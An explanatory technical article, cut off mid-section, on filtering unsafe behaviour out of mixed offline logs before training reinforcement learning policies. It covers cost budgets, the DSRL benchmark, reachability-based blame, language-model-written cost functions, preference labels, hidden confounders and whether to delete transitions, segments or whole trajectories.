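# Filtering unsafe behaviour out of mixed offline logs before training a policy

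## What are mixed offline logs, and what does filtering them for safety mean?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, called an offline log. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes in the current state of a system and returns an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its actions collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Ordinary (online) training does this by trial and error. In the offline setting described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the learner instead uses a static dataset produced by some behaviour policy, possibly unknown, and has no contact with the environment until training ends.

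Logs of real activity usually include some behaviour that nobody would want a machine to copy. Filtering for safety means deleting the unsafe part and training on the rest. "Unsafe" can describe either what happened in an episode or the policy that was acting in it, and these two definitions often lead to deleting different records.

### Why train from logs at all

A policy that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and in some settings those mistakes hurt people. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where the actions are tests and therapies, and trying a partly trained policy on patients is unacceptable. But existing treatment histories already record what physicians chose and what followed. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. In all of these settings,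 people are part of the environment and nobody can simulate them accurately, so experiments have to take place in the real environment. Logging the normal operation of such a system doesn't require changing how it makes decisions.

Offline training removes only the danger of trial and error during training. The finished policy still has to act, and it may meet situations that the log hardly covers. The learner also cannot explore to find better behaviour, so if the log has no examples of a good way to do the task, it may be unable to discover one.

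### What a log contains, and why it is usually a mixture

A transition is the smallest record in a log. It contains the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$, the cost $c$ (a number that marks a safety violation) and the next state $s'$. A trajectory is all the transitions of one episode, in order. A segment is a short run of consecutive transitions from a trajectory.

Few logs come from a single policy. A hospital's records come from many physicians, and a company's robots run several versions of their software in a year. Research datasets are mixed too. *D4RL* (2020), for years the standard benchmark for offline learning without safety constraints, contains logs from hand-designed planners, human demonstrators, and random or trained policies. Some of its datasets are deliberately mixed. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the "medium-expert"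 sets as half expert demonstrations and half weaker trajectories, and the "medium-replay" sets as everything a policy did while learning, until it reached a middling score.

Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write a mixed log as a union of sub-datasets,

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathcal{D}_1 \cup \mathcal{D}_2 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{D}_k,$$

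where policy $\pi_i$ produced every trajectory in $\mathcal{D}_i$. Their formulation makes each $\pi_i$ deterministic and keeps $k$ modest. This is a clean picture of a log from, say, three software releases. It fits a replay set less well, because a policy in training changes with every update and there is no natural number $k$ of policies to count.

The log often doesn't show which $\mathcal{D}_i$ a record belongs to. Minari, an open-source format and library in which the Farama Foundation hosts 338 datasets, has a field for the name of the algorithm that generated the data, but the field is optional and applies to the whole dataset (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026). The metadata that the library computes for each episode are reward statistics, which make it easy to keep, for instance, the top tenth of episodes by reward. A creator can attach other labels to each episode, such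 as the name of the policy, but has to think of doing so when recording the data. The library can also merge compatible datasets with a single command, so new mixtures are easy to produce.

### Cost, budget and the constrained decision process

A trajectory's total cost is the sum over its steps, $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$, and its total reward is $R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t$. The budget, written $\kappa$, is the total cost that an episode may incur and still count as safe. The usual mathematical setting for safe learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards; the constrained version adds the cost. Write $\bar{R}(\pi)$ and $\bar{C}(\pi)$ for the average total reward and average total cost of the episodes that a policy $\pi$ produces. The task is then to find the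 policy

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \,:\, \bar{C}(\pi) \le \kappa} \bar{R}(\pi) .$$

In words: get as much reward as possible on average, while keeping cost on average within the budget.

For filtering, it matters that this definition allows some violations whenever the budget is above zero. In the simulated running tasks common in this field, a robot incurs cost at any step where it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. If each such step adds a cost of 1, a budget of 10 in a 200-step episode allows violations in one step out of twenty.

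The constraint applies to an average over episodes. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy's cost is 0 in nine episodes and 90 in the tenth. Its average cost is 9, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though one trajectory has nine times the budgeted cost. An unsafe policy can also produce trajectories that stay within budget. A log therefore directly shows whether a trajectory is safe, but not whether the policy that produced it is.

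### Cloning, distribution shift and pessimism

The simplest way to turn a log into a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. Cloning maximises the sum of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the log's state-action pairs and uses neither rewards nor costs. A cloned policy can therefore learn about safety only through the choice of records, which is why filtering and cloning are so often used together.

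Cloning trains the network on states that the behaviour policies visited, but once deployed it visits states that its own actions lead to. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Suppose that the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on familiar states and that an episode lasts $H$ steps. Levine and colleagues show that even if every recorded action was optimal, the best possible general bound on the expected number of mistakes per episode is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant (unrelated to cost). With $H = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $H^2\epsilon$ is 100. If an expert could instead label the states that the learner visits, the corresponding term would be $H\epsilon$, or 0.1. The difference arises because one mistake can lead the policy to unfamiliar states, where the error rate $\epsilon$ no longer holds and more mistakes follow. This is a worst case, and on many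 tasks the policy makes fewer mistakes. A filter that removes records also changes which states are familiar.

Offline methods that do use rewards estimate the long-run value of each action, and they run into a related problem. Jiang and Xie explain it with a choice among slot machines. To add numbers to their example, suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1, and the log shows machine A averaging 0.7 over a thousand plays and machine B averaging 0.9 over two. Choosing the higher average means choosing B based on only two plays. A more careful rule compares the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.66 for A and 0 for B, and chooses A.

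This is pessimism, the habit of assigning low value to behaviour that the data do not cover. For tasks with many steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a subtraction. In simplified notation, the pessimistic value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_{\text{low}} = r_{\text{est}} + F_{\text{est}} - u,$$

where $r_{\text{est}}$ is the estimated immediate reward, $F_{\text{est}}$ the estimated value of what follows, and $u$ a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is small where the log has many examples of that action in that state and large where it has few. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave an early theoretical case for the approach. They bounded the shortfall of a pessimistic learner without assuming that the dataset covers everything, and showed that in the worst case no other method can do better.

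A pessimistic learner penalises actions for which the log has little data, whether or not they are dangerous. If the log contains thousands of examples of a hazardous but high-reward manoeuvre, a pessimistic learner that looks only at reward has no reason to avoid it. Deleting those examples makes the manoeuvre unfamiliar, so the learner lowers its estimated value. A cloned policy has no value estimates, so this penalty does not apply to it.

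### The DSRL benchmark

Most experiments on this subject use DSRL, a collection of datasets that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It covers 38 tasks and has a little over 75,000 trajectories, all from simulation. Twenty-one tasks come from SafetyGymnasium, where simple robots seek goals, press buttons, push objects or run in circles amid hazards, and legged robots run under a speed limit. Eight shorter tasks come from BulletSafetyGym. The remaining nine are driving tasks in the MetaDrive simulator, where cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

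The benchmark's robot data comes from running a suite of safe-learning algorithms online in a simulator while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit during training. The episodes range from fast and reckless under a loose limit to timid under a tight one. The policies' actions were also kept fairly random to spread the data further. The driving logs come from a standard driver model run with varying aggressiveness.

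They then merged the runs and thinned them with a density filter. The filter treats each trajectory as a point on a plane, with total cost on one axis and total reward on the other, and discards trajectories from crowded regions. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a slightly earlier paper from the same group, describes a simple version of this step, which divides the plane into a grid, keeps a fixed number of random trajectories in each cell and drops the others.

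The thinning gives learners a broad range of behaviour, but it also distorts the proportions. If a policy went over budget once in a hundred episodes, thinning keeps those rare episodes because they lie in sparse regions, and removes most of the ordinary ones. The share of unsafe trajectories in a DSRL dataset is therefore a poor guide to how often any policy failed, and a result that depends on that share may not hold for a log from everyday operation.

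A released dataset has seven arrays: observations, next observations, actions, rewards, costs, and two markers for how an episode ended. None of them identifies the policy that chose the actions.

To score a trained policy, DSRL divides its average episode cost $C_\pi$ by the budget,

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ here is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A value of 1 means that the policy spends exactly its budget, and anything above 1 counts as unsafe. Reward gets a similar rescaling, against the lowest and highest totals on record for the task.

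The published scores can be misleading because each one averages over three budgets as well as over random seeds and evaluation episodes. For example, with budgets of 10, 20 and 40, a policy whose cost is always 15 has cost ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and about 0.38, which average to 0.875. The table would mark this policy as safe, although it exceeds the strictest budget by 50%. Some later work avoids this problem by fixing one budget per task and reporting raw cost. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this while still using fifteen of the DSRL tasks.

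### Two meanings of filtering for safety

An outcome filter keeps or discards records according to what happened in them. The simplest version keeps every trajectory with $C(\tau) \le \kappa$ and needs only the cost column of the log. Haroon and Fleming use the same criterion to define an unsafe trajectory. The benchmark's BC-Safe baseline clones the trajectories this filter keeps, and it stays within budget on most DSRL tasks but loses some reward. An outcome filter can also work on pieces shorter than an episode, but it then needs a way to judge steps that precede the damage. These include steps in infeasible states, where no rule has been broken yet but no policy can avoid a violation.

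A source filter keeps or drops trajectories according to the policy that produced them. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, it keeps all of $\mathcal{D}_i$ if the expected cost of $\pi_i$ is within budget, and otherwise drops all of it, including the episodes that went well. The filter needs a label identifying which policy produced each trajectory and a sound estimate of that policy's average cost, but logs seldom include either. The cost limit that an algorithm had during training is a poor substitute for the estimate, since a policy that is still learning can exceed its limit.

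The phrase "unsafe-policy transitions" can refer to transitions from episodes that turned out to be unsafe, or to transitions from a policy that is generally unsafe, regardless of how the particular episode went. The distinction matters because one policy can produce both safe and unsafe episodes by chance. In their decision-transformer paper, Liu and colleagues warn of "lucky" trajectories, which have high reward and low cost even though a poor policy produced them. In the DSRL benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues point out that a robot in the goal-seeking tasks sometimes starts with a clear path to its target and arrives without a violation, however carelessly it moves. An outcome filter keeps such an episode, while a source filter would drop it and would keep the occasional over-budget episode from a policy that is safe on average.

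Suppose a delivery robot has a log of 1,000 episodes. Half come from a careful policy that takes a long route and never falls, and half come from a hasty policy that takes a shortcut past the stairs and falls in 10% of its episodes. The cost signal is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the cost budget is 0. The log contains 500 uneventful trips by the long route, 450 uneventful trips past the stairs and 50 trips with a fall. An outcome filter applied to whole trajectories removes only the 50 trips with a fall. A source filter also removes the 450 uneventful trips past the stairs, but it requires knowing which policy produced each episode.

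## How can a logged step be judged safe or unsafe after the fact?

A logged step can be unsafe because it breaks a rule itself, because it belongs to an episode that exceeds its budget, or because it makes a later violation unavoidable. Steps are often unsafe in one sense but not another. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard for a single step breaks a rule, but the whole episode may still count as safe under a budget of 25. A driver who approaches a stopped lorry too fast breaks no rule against collisions until the impact, although the collision was unavoidable before then.

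The cost column of a log is enough to check the rule and the budget, but it doesn't show when a violation became unavoidable. That depends on whether other actions could have prevented it, and the log records only the actions taken.

### The point of no return

Control engineers have a precise way to define the point of no return, which they call reachability analysis. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, apply it to offline logs. Let $h(s)$ measure the violation in state $s$, so that $h(s)$ is positive if the state breaks a rule and zero or negative if it doesn't. The feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can keep $h$ at or below zero forever. To find out whether a state belongs to it, one computes the reachability value

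$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_{t \ge 0}\; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

Each policy run from $s$ has a worst violation, the largest it ever incurs, and $V(s)$ is the smallest of these across all policies. If $V(s) \le 0$, some policy can still avoid all violations. If $V(s) > 0$, no policy can, and the state is infeasible even if $s$ itself is not a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls such states dead ends.

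$Q(s,a)$ is defined in the same way as $V(s)$, except that the first action is fixed as $a$. A step can be judged at fault if $V(s_t) \le 0$ and $Q(s_t, a_t) > 0$, because the situation was recoverable before the action and unrecoverable after it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate dead ends with a car that has to brake before an obstacle. To put numbers on their example, suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, the driver can brake but not steer, and full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping then takes $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres. The log has two records per second. The driver coasts until the fourth second and then brakes fully.

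| Time (s) | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Action | Crash still avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55 | 20 | 40 | coast | yes |
| 3.0 | 45 | 20 | 40 | coast | yes |
| 3.5 | 35 | 20 | 40 | coast | no |
| 4.0 | 25 | 20 | 40 | full brake | no |
| 4.5 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 30.6 | full brake | no |
| 5.0 | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 | full brake | no |
| 5.5 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 15.6 | full brake | no |

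The car hits the obstacle at about 5.55 seconds, so the cost signal falls on the step that begins at 5.5 seconds. But the mistake was made in the step that began at 3.0 seconds, when the driver coasted past the last point at which braking would have prevented the crash. A filter that deletes only steps with a positive cost would remove half a second of correct emergency braking and keep the mistake. Deleting the last two seconds before the crash would be worse, because it would remove every example of braking in the episode and leave the coasting at 45 metres in the training data for the policy to copy.

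Some logs stop before the violation happens. Xue and colleagues describe robot data collection in which staff halt the machine whenever it is about to hit something. The final state breaks no rule and the episode's total cost is zero, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. The episode counts as safe under both the cost column and the budget test.

The definition treats a single violation as failure, so it fits a budget of zero. With a budget of 25, whether a state is still recoverable also depends on how much of it the episode has already used, so the state description would have to include the remaining budget. The definition also works best when the same action always has the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues leave randomness out of their proofs. On an icy road, braking at 45 metres might work nine times in ten, and then someone has to decide how likely a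 crash must be before it counts as unavoidable.

### Estimating the value from logged actions

If a record of every possible action existed, one could compute the value by working backwards from the violations:

$$V(s) = \max\{\, h(s),\; \min_{a} V(s') \,\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. A state is feasible if it breaks no rule now and at least one action leads to another feasible state. The trouble is the minimum over actions. A log has one action for each visit to a state, and estimates for the other actions would be guesses about situations that nobody recorded.

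Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-OCBF* that using only the logged action avoids the guesses, but measures how safe each state was for the behaviour policy. If that policy was bad at avoiding danger, too many states will look unsafe. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same error with a beginner who drives off narrow roads several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, when an expert could have kept the car on all of them.

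This error makes a filter mark the wrong step as unsafe. Suppose ten logged drivers reach the state at 45 metres. Nine coast and crash, and one brakes and stops. If a crash scores $+1$ and a safe stop scores $-1$, the average is 0.8. Because the average is positive, the state appears infeasible, and the filter marks some earlier step as unsafe instead of the nine drivers' coasting.

Expectile regression reduces the problem by penalising errors unequally. In tasks with a speed limit, Xue and colleagues give an error a weight of 0.95 if the estimate lies above the data and 0.05 if it lies below, which pulls the estimate towards the best outcome in the log. For the ten drivers, the estimate is about $-0.36$, so the state now counts as feasible and the nine coasting steps are at fault. Tayal and colleagues use an expectile method for the same reason. But if no driver had braked at 45 metres,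 no method confined to logged actions could have shown that braking there works.

How far back can blame reach? In practice these methods discount the future by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which keeps the learning stable. Xue and colleagues prove that an infeasible state whose violation comes $k$ steps later has a value of at least

$$h_{\min} + \gamma^{k}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}),$$

where $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\max}$ are the scores for a safe and an unsafe state. With scores of $-1$ and $+1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this floor stays above zero for 68 steps and then drops below it. That is ample for the braking car, where the delay is five steps. In a hospital log with one record per hour it covers less than three days, and beyond that nothing guarantees that the calculation will mark the state as infeasible. A larger $\gamma$ reaches further back but makes learning harder. Other researchers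 have applied the search for dead ends to medicine, as Zhang and colleagues note, and there harm can follow a mistake by much longer than it does on the road.

### Running a cost function over old records

All of this assumes that someone can tell which states break a rule. The most convenient way to do so is with a cost function, a short program that reads a recorded state and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. It can label an entire archive, and if the rule changes, a new version can relabel the same records. Haroon and Fleming point out that writing the function is the hard part.

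Xue and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for this. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot has to push a box past hazards and pillars. Coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar counts as unsafe. The log contains radar readings, not distances. An object $d$ metres away gives a reading of $(3-d)/3$, so 0.3 metres corresponds to a reading of 0.9. Xue and colleagues told the model to be cautious, because they wanted states close to a violation to count as unsafe too. To pass their check, each of the model's drafts had to flag all of 100 samples known to be unsafe and between 10% and 30% of the samples known to be safe.

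The first draft set the limit at 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe samples as unsafe. When told to be more conservative, the model raised the limits to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, which flagged 40%. The third draft used the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

All the flagged samples had obeyed the rule. A filter meant only to enforce the rule would have discarded 2% of its good data with the first draft and 40% with the second, though the two differ by only 30 centimetres. A filter meant to remove infeasible states would be right to drop some of these samples, but a distance limit can't identify them. In the braking example, 45 metres is enough room at 20 metres per second but not at 25, where stopping takes 62.5 metres. A cost function that ignores speed will therefore flag safe slow approaches or miss unsafe fast ones.

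In a second task, a two-legged walking robot has to stay below a speed of 2.3415. The simulator can register a violation during a step, but the log stores only the speed at the end of the step. If the robot exceeds the limit and slows down again before the step ends, the record looks safe, and no careful wording can fix that. The model's first function flagged any speed within 5% of the limit and caught 98 of the 100 known violations. A margin of 10% caught 99, and the model then widened it to 15%. Each widening also flags more steps on which the robot stayed below the limit, because a stored speed just under the limit can come from either a safe or an unsafe step.

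Xue and colleagues could find these gaps only because they had kept 100 confirmed violations to test against. The policies they later trained on safe-only data had an average cost of 1.45 times the limit when they used the model's first draft unchanged, and 0.60 times the limit after up to ten rounds of checking and correction. Someone with an old log and no confirmed violations could measure how many records a function flags, but not how many violations it misses. The method also requires the log to record the relevant quantities as numbers. Xue and colleagues say it doesn't yet work on camera images, because current models can't write accurate enough cost functions for them.

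### Safe and unsafe labels on segments

People may be able to recognise unsafe behaviour even when nobody can write down a rule for it. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) built a method called PReSa on this kind of judgment. It trains on pairs of segments. A labeller decides which segment in each pair does the task better and whether each segment is safe.

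PReSa begins by cloning all the segments, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then trains a new policy $\pi$ and gives each segment $\sigma$ the score

$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the clone to take the actions in the segment. Let $z$ be the average score of all segments, and let $y$ be $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. PReSa treats

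$$p(y \mid \sigma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y(\psi(\sigma) - z)}}$$

as the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly. Training makes the policy agree with the task preferences as well as it can, on condition that the average of $p$ stays above a level such as 0.9. Unsafe segments thus remain in the data as examples of what to avoid, and the method never has to learn a cost function.

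Most of the tests used artificial labels. Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments from each DSRL dataset and computed the safety labels from its cost column. They set each segment's budget in proportion to its length, so if 200-step episodes have a budget of 10, a 64-step segment gets 3.2. If all the consecutive segments of an episode are within their budgets, the whole episode is too. But an episode can be within budget when one of its segments is not, because violations come in bursts. For example, an episode with eight violations in a row and none elsewhere is within its budget of 10, but a segment that contains all eight exceeds 3.2. The labels also depend heavily on the chosen budget. In a task where a ball-shaped robot runs along a track, 20% of the segments were safe under an episode budget of 10, and 40% under a budget of 40.

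In the scores that Gong and colleagues list, PReSa and BC-Safe each stayed within budget on 31 of the 38 DSRL tasks, though BC-Safe needs the cost of every trajectory. On average, PReSa earned less reward than BC-Safe in the two robot suites and more in the driving suite. On two running tasks, PReSa's cost was four and almost six times the budget.

Like other DSRL scores, these are averages over three budgets. PReSa's listed cost ratio is 0.72 for a task with a circling drone, and Gong and colleagues also give the ratio for each budget: 1.34, 0.55 and 0.29. The policy therefore exceeded the strictest budget by about a third.

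More labels lowered the average cost ratio, but only slightly beyond 2,000 pairs. Across the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, the ratio was 2.01 with 100 labelled pairs, 1.09 with 500, 0.84 with 2,000 and 0.81 with 10,000.

Gong and colleagues also had people label recordings of two tasks in a driving simulator, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The recordings came from policies the team had trained with various cost functions. People labelled task success and safety in separate sessions, and gave an overall preference covering both in another. They later judged the finished policies' driving without knowing which method had produced it. They rated 87% of PReSa's drives as safe at the intersection and 83% at the U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for a policy trained only on the overall preferences. Asking about safety separately seems to help, but gaps of seven and ten points are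 weak evidence with only ten drives per method in each of three training runs.

When harm is delayed, segment labels can mark the wrong segment as unsafe. If the braking log is split at 3.5 seconds, labelling by the cost column makes the earlier segment safe and the later one unsafe. But the mistake is in the earlier segment, and the later one is mostly full braking, so a policy trained to avoid unsafe segments would learn to avoid braking. A human labeller might do better, but would have to notice from the clip that a car 35 metres from an obstacle is going too fast to stop. A segment should be long enough to contain both the mistake and its result, so a cautious labeller needs to know roughly how far apart the two are before splitting the log.

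### Comparing clips

Comparisons ask even less of the labeller, who only has to say which of two clips looks safer. Haroon and Fleming trained a network on such comparisons to assign a safety value $v(s)$ to each state (a learned score, where higher means safer). The model assumes that the probability of preferring clip $A$ to clip $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ safer than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}},$$

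where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the sums of the values over all the states in each clip.

On every task, the learned values fell as a violation came closer, although the labels reflected only the cost within each clip. This is probably because states shortly before a violation tend to appear in the same clips as the violation, so they also get low values. In the navigation tasks, a map of the values over the floor roughly reproduced the positions of the hazards, which the network had never been given. Values like these are close to what one would want for identifying the early steps that lead to a violation.

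The values of single states are unreliable because training constrains only their sums. If two states always appear together, values of 3 and 1 fit the comparisons as well as 1 and 3. Haroon and Fleming trained the network several times from different random starting points and checked how far the runs agreed on the most extreme one percent of transitions. The overlap ranged from 39% to 92%, depending on the task and the run. When they averaged the values over whole trajectories, the rankings were reliable on every task, so values trained on comparisons can be used to sort episodes but are poor evidence about a particular step.

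Comparisons also can't establish whether a clip is acceptable, only whether it is safer than another, so someone still has to judge some episodes against the budget before choosing a cutoff.

### One judgment per episode

The least detailed label that Haroon and Fleming used is a single bit recording whether a whole episode exceeded its budget. They collected these labels mainly to calibrate a filter, but they also tried a simpler approach. They trained a classifier on the labels alone, used it to score every trajectory in the dataset, and cloned the trajectories that scored best.

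With 50, 100, 200 or 400 labelled episodes, this produced policies within budget on 11 to 13 of 15 DSRL tasks. DSRL averages about two thousand trajectories per task, so 50 labels cover roughly a fortieth of a typical dataset and 200 cover a tenth. Cloning only the truly safe trajectories, which requires labelling every trajectory, produced policies within budget on 12 tasks. Adding the clip comparisons to the same number of episode labels raised the count from 11 to 12. Replacing the single-bit labels with exact costs did not improve the results.

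This result is surprisingly strong for so little information, and it suggests that whole episodes are easy to tell apart in these tasks. A robot that runs over the speed limit does so for much of an episode, and a robot that cuts through hazards visits places that a careful one avoids. A few dozen examples are enough to learn such a pattern. However, Haroon and Fleming took all the labels from the benchmark's own cost function, so the classifier was not tested on labels from a tired or inconsistent judge. DSRL's density filter had also spread the trajectories evenly between safe and reckless behaviour. In an everyday log with one dangerous episode in a thousand, a random sample of 200 would probably contain none, and the classifier would have no dangerous examples to learn from.

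Some methods don't even need labels on individual episodes. OSIL, a 2026 method that Haroon and Fleming mention, infers a cost for each step from a preference for one whole dataset over another.

### Cases near the budget and wrong labels

With a budget of 25, a yes-or-no label groups a cost of 26 with a cost of 260, and a cost of 25 with a cost of zero. A policy that clones every episode within the budget copies many that barely passed, so a small copying error is enough to push it over the limit. Haroon and Fleming give this as a reason policies trained on their comparison-based ranking had somewhat lower costs than BC-Safe. On the eleven tasks where both stayed within budget, the average cost was 46% of the budget with the ranking and 53% with BC-Safe. Yes-or-no labels with a lower limit, say 20, could give a similar margin but would leave less training data.

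People are also most likely to misjudge episodes near the limit. Someone who watches a thousand steps of driving will hardly notice the difference between 24 and 26 violations. Such mistakes do little harm, since an episode with 26 violations is nearly as good an example as one with 24, but calling an episode with 260 violations safe is much worse.

Gong and colleagues tested errors of a harsher kind by flipping safety labels at random in four tasks.

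| Task | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| Ball, circling | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Drone, circling | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

The figures are PReSa's cost ratios, where anything above 1 exceeds the cost limit. All four policies stayed within the limit when 10% of the labels were wrong, three did at 20% and two at 30%. A task's initial margin seems to matter, since the circling drone started closest to its limit and was the first to cross it.

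Random labelling errors partly cancel out. But if a labeller always misses the same thing, such as a car that is going too fast to stop but hasn't hit anything yet, more labels from the same person won't correct the errors. Flipping labels at random doesn't test for such consistent errors.

### Information that the operator had and the log lacks

People act on some information that never gets into a log. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives the examples of a driver who makes eye contact with another driver and a clinician who looks at a patient without writing down what they see. If the missing information affected both the decision and the outcome, a good action can look bad in the log.

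They show this with a small calculation, which is easiest to follow in medical terms. Suppose that a third of patients look gravely ill, and that the record omits this. A strong treatment works for 1/4 of the gravely ill and 1/2 of the others. A mild treatment works for 1/6 and 1/3. The strong treatment is better for everyone, but the doctor gives it only to the gravely ill and gives the mild one to the rest. The log will show a success rate of 25% for the strong treatment and 33% for the mild one. If every patient received the same treatment, the strong one would succeed in

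$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 42\%$$

of cases and the mild one in about 28%. A filter that discards the treatment with the worse record would discard the better treatment. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the log would still show 25% and 33%, only with more certainty.

Hidden information can also make a correct label harmful. Suppose a driver at a junction makes eye contact with another driver, sees that the other is giving way, and pulls out. Every test described above would correctly label the step as safe, because it incurs no safety penalty, stays well within any safety budget, and never makes a crash unavoidable. But the log holds only positions and speeds, so a policy that clones the step learns to pull out in front of approaching cars.

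An incomplete log doesn't always cause this bias. Linial and colleagues distinguish the case where the operator saw no more than the log contains, so that decisions depend only on recorded information. D4RL's standard datasets are free of hidden influences by construction, and the same should hold for any simulator log that stores the observations its automatic policies acted on. None of the labelling experiments by Xue, Gong or Haroon and their co-authors used records of real traffic or real patients, so their success rates come from settings where this problem hardly arises. For logs where it does arise, Linial and colleagues list the remedies that others have tried: intervening in the system to see what changes, adding a second source of data, or estimating how large the hidden influence could be and allowing for it during training.

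## Should the filter remove single transitions, segments or whole trajectories?

Even when every violation is labelled, a filter can delete only the transition in which the violation happened, a segment around it, or the whole trajectory. Deleting only a transition or a short segment wastes less data, but it keeps more of the behaviour that led to the violation and leaves a gap in the trajectory.

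### What remains after deleting the fall

In the delivery robot's log, 500 of the 1,000 episodes go past the stairs, and 50 of those end in a fall. If the filter deletes only the 50 transitions in which the robot falls, all 500 approaches to the stairs stay in the log. A clone then still takes the shortcut in half of its episodes and falls in about 5% of all episodes, as often as the robots in the original log. The same cut would also keep the mistake in the braking example.

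The deletion also changes how the world appears to behave. Let $f(s,a)$ be the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads straight to a violation. After the filter has deleted those outcomes, the probability of any safe next state $s'$ appears to be

$$P_{\text{filtered}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)}{1 - f(s,a)} .$$

For the robot at the stairs, $f$ is 0.1. The true chance of getting past is 0.9, but the filtered log contains 450 successes in 450 attempts. More data won't correct this, because the filter deletes every new fall too.

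Removing the 50 whole trips produces the same 450 out of 450, and a clone of the remaining 950 trips would still fall in about 4.7% of its episodes. Removing whole trips can also distort the data on earlier steps. Suppose the wheels slip in the hall on 20% of shortcut trips, and the robot then falls 30% of the time after a slip and 5% of the time otherwise, which gives the same 10% overall. After the filter removes every trip with a fall, the wheels slip in only 16% of the remaining shortcut trips. Deleting single transitions would have kept that figure at 20%. This bias arises only where the same action can have different results. The physics in most simulators is deterministic, so we can learn little about the bias from benchmark scores.

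### Gaps in the chain of values

Cloning needs only pairs of states and actions, so it can skip a missing step. Methods that estimate long-run reward can't, because they calculate the value of each step from the value of the next. In Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and training moves it towards the target

$$y = r + \mathbf{1}(s')\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') .$$

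The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s')$ is 0 if $s'$ ends the episode and 1 otherwise. If the filter deletes the transition that starts in $s'$, the episode no longer includes what came next, and someone has to decide what target to use.

The learner usually handles the gap in one of three ways. It can treat the gap as terminal, meaning the episode ended there. It can treat the gap as truncated, meaning the episode went on but the recording stopped. Or it can mask the transition that leads into the gap, leaving that transition out of training.

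To compare them, suppose that the robot loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for a delivery, and loses 100 for a fall. From the hall, the long route takes six steps and is worth 4 points. The shortcut takes two steps, and any fall happens on the second. With no discounting, the shortcut's estimated value from the hall is as follows.

| Treatment of the 50 deleted falls | Value in those 50 trips | Average over the shortcut trips used |
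|---|---|---|
| No deletion | −102 | −3 |
| Terminal | −1 | 7.1 |
| Truncated | 8 | 8 |
| Masked | left out | 8 |

With the full log the robot would take the long route. With any of the three treatments it would take the shortcut.

If the gap counts as terminal, the trip seems to end without incident at the top of the stairs. Here the trip loses the delivery bonus, which lowers the average a little. If the reward were only the time penalty, ending early would score better than arriving, because the robot would stop losing points. A learner that adds up future safety costs would also find none after the gap and rate the top of the stairs as safe.

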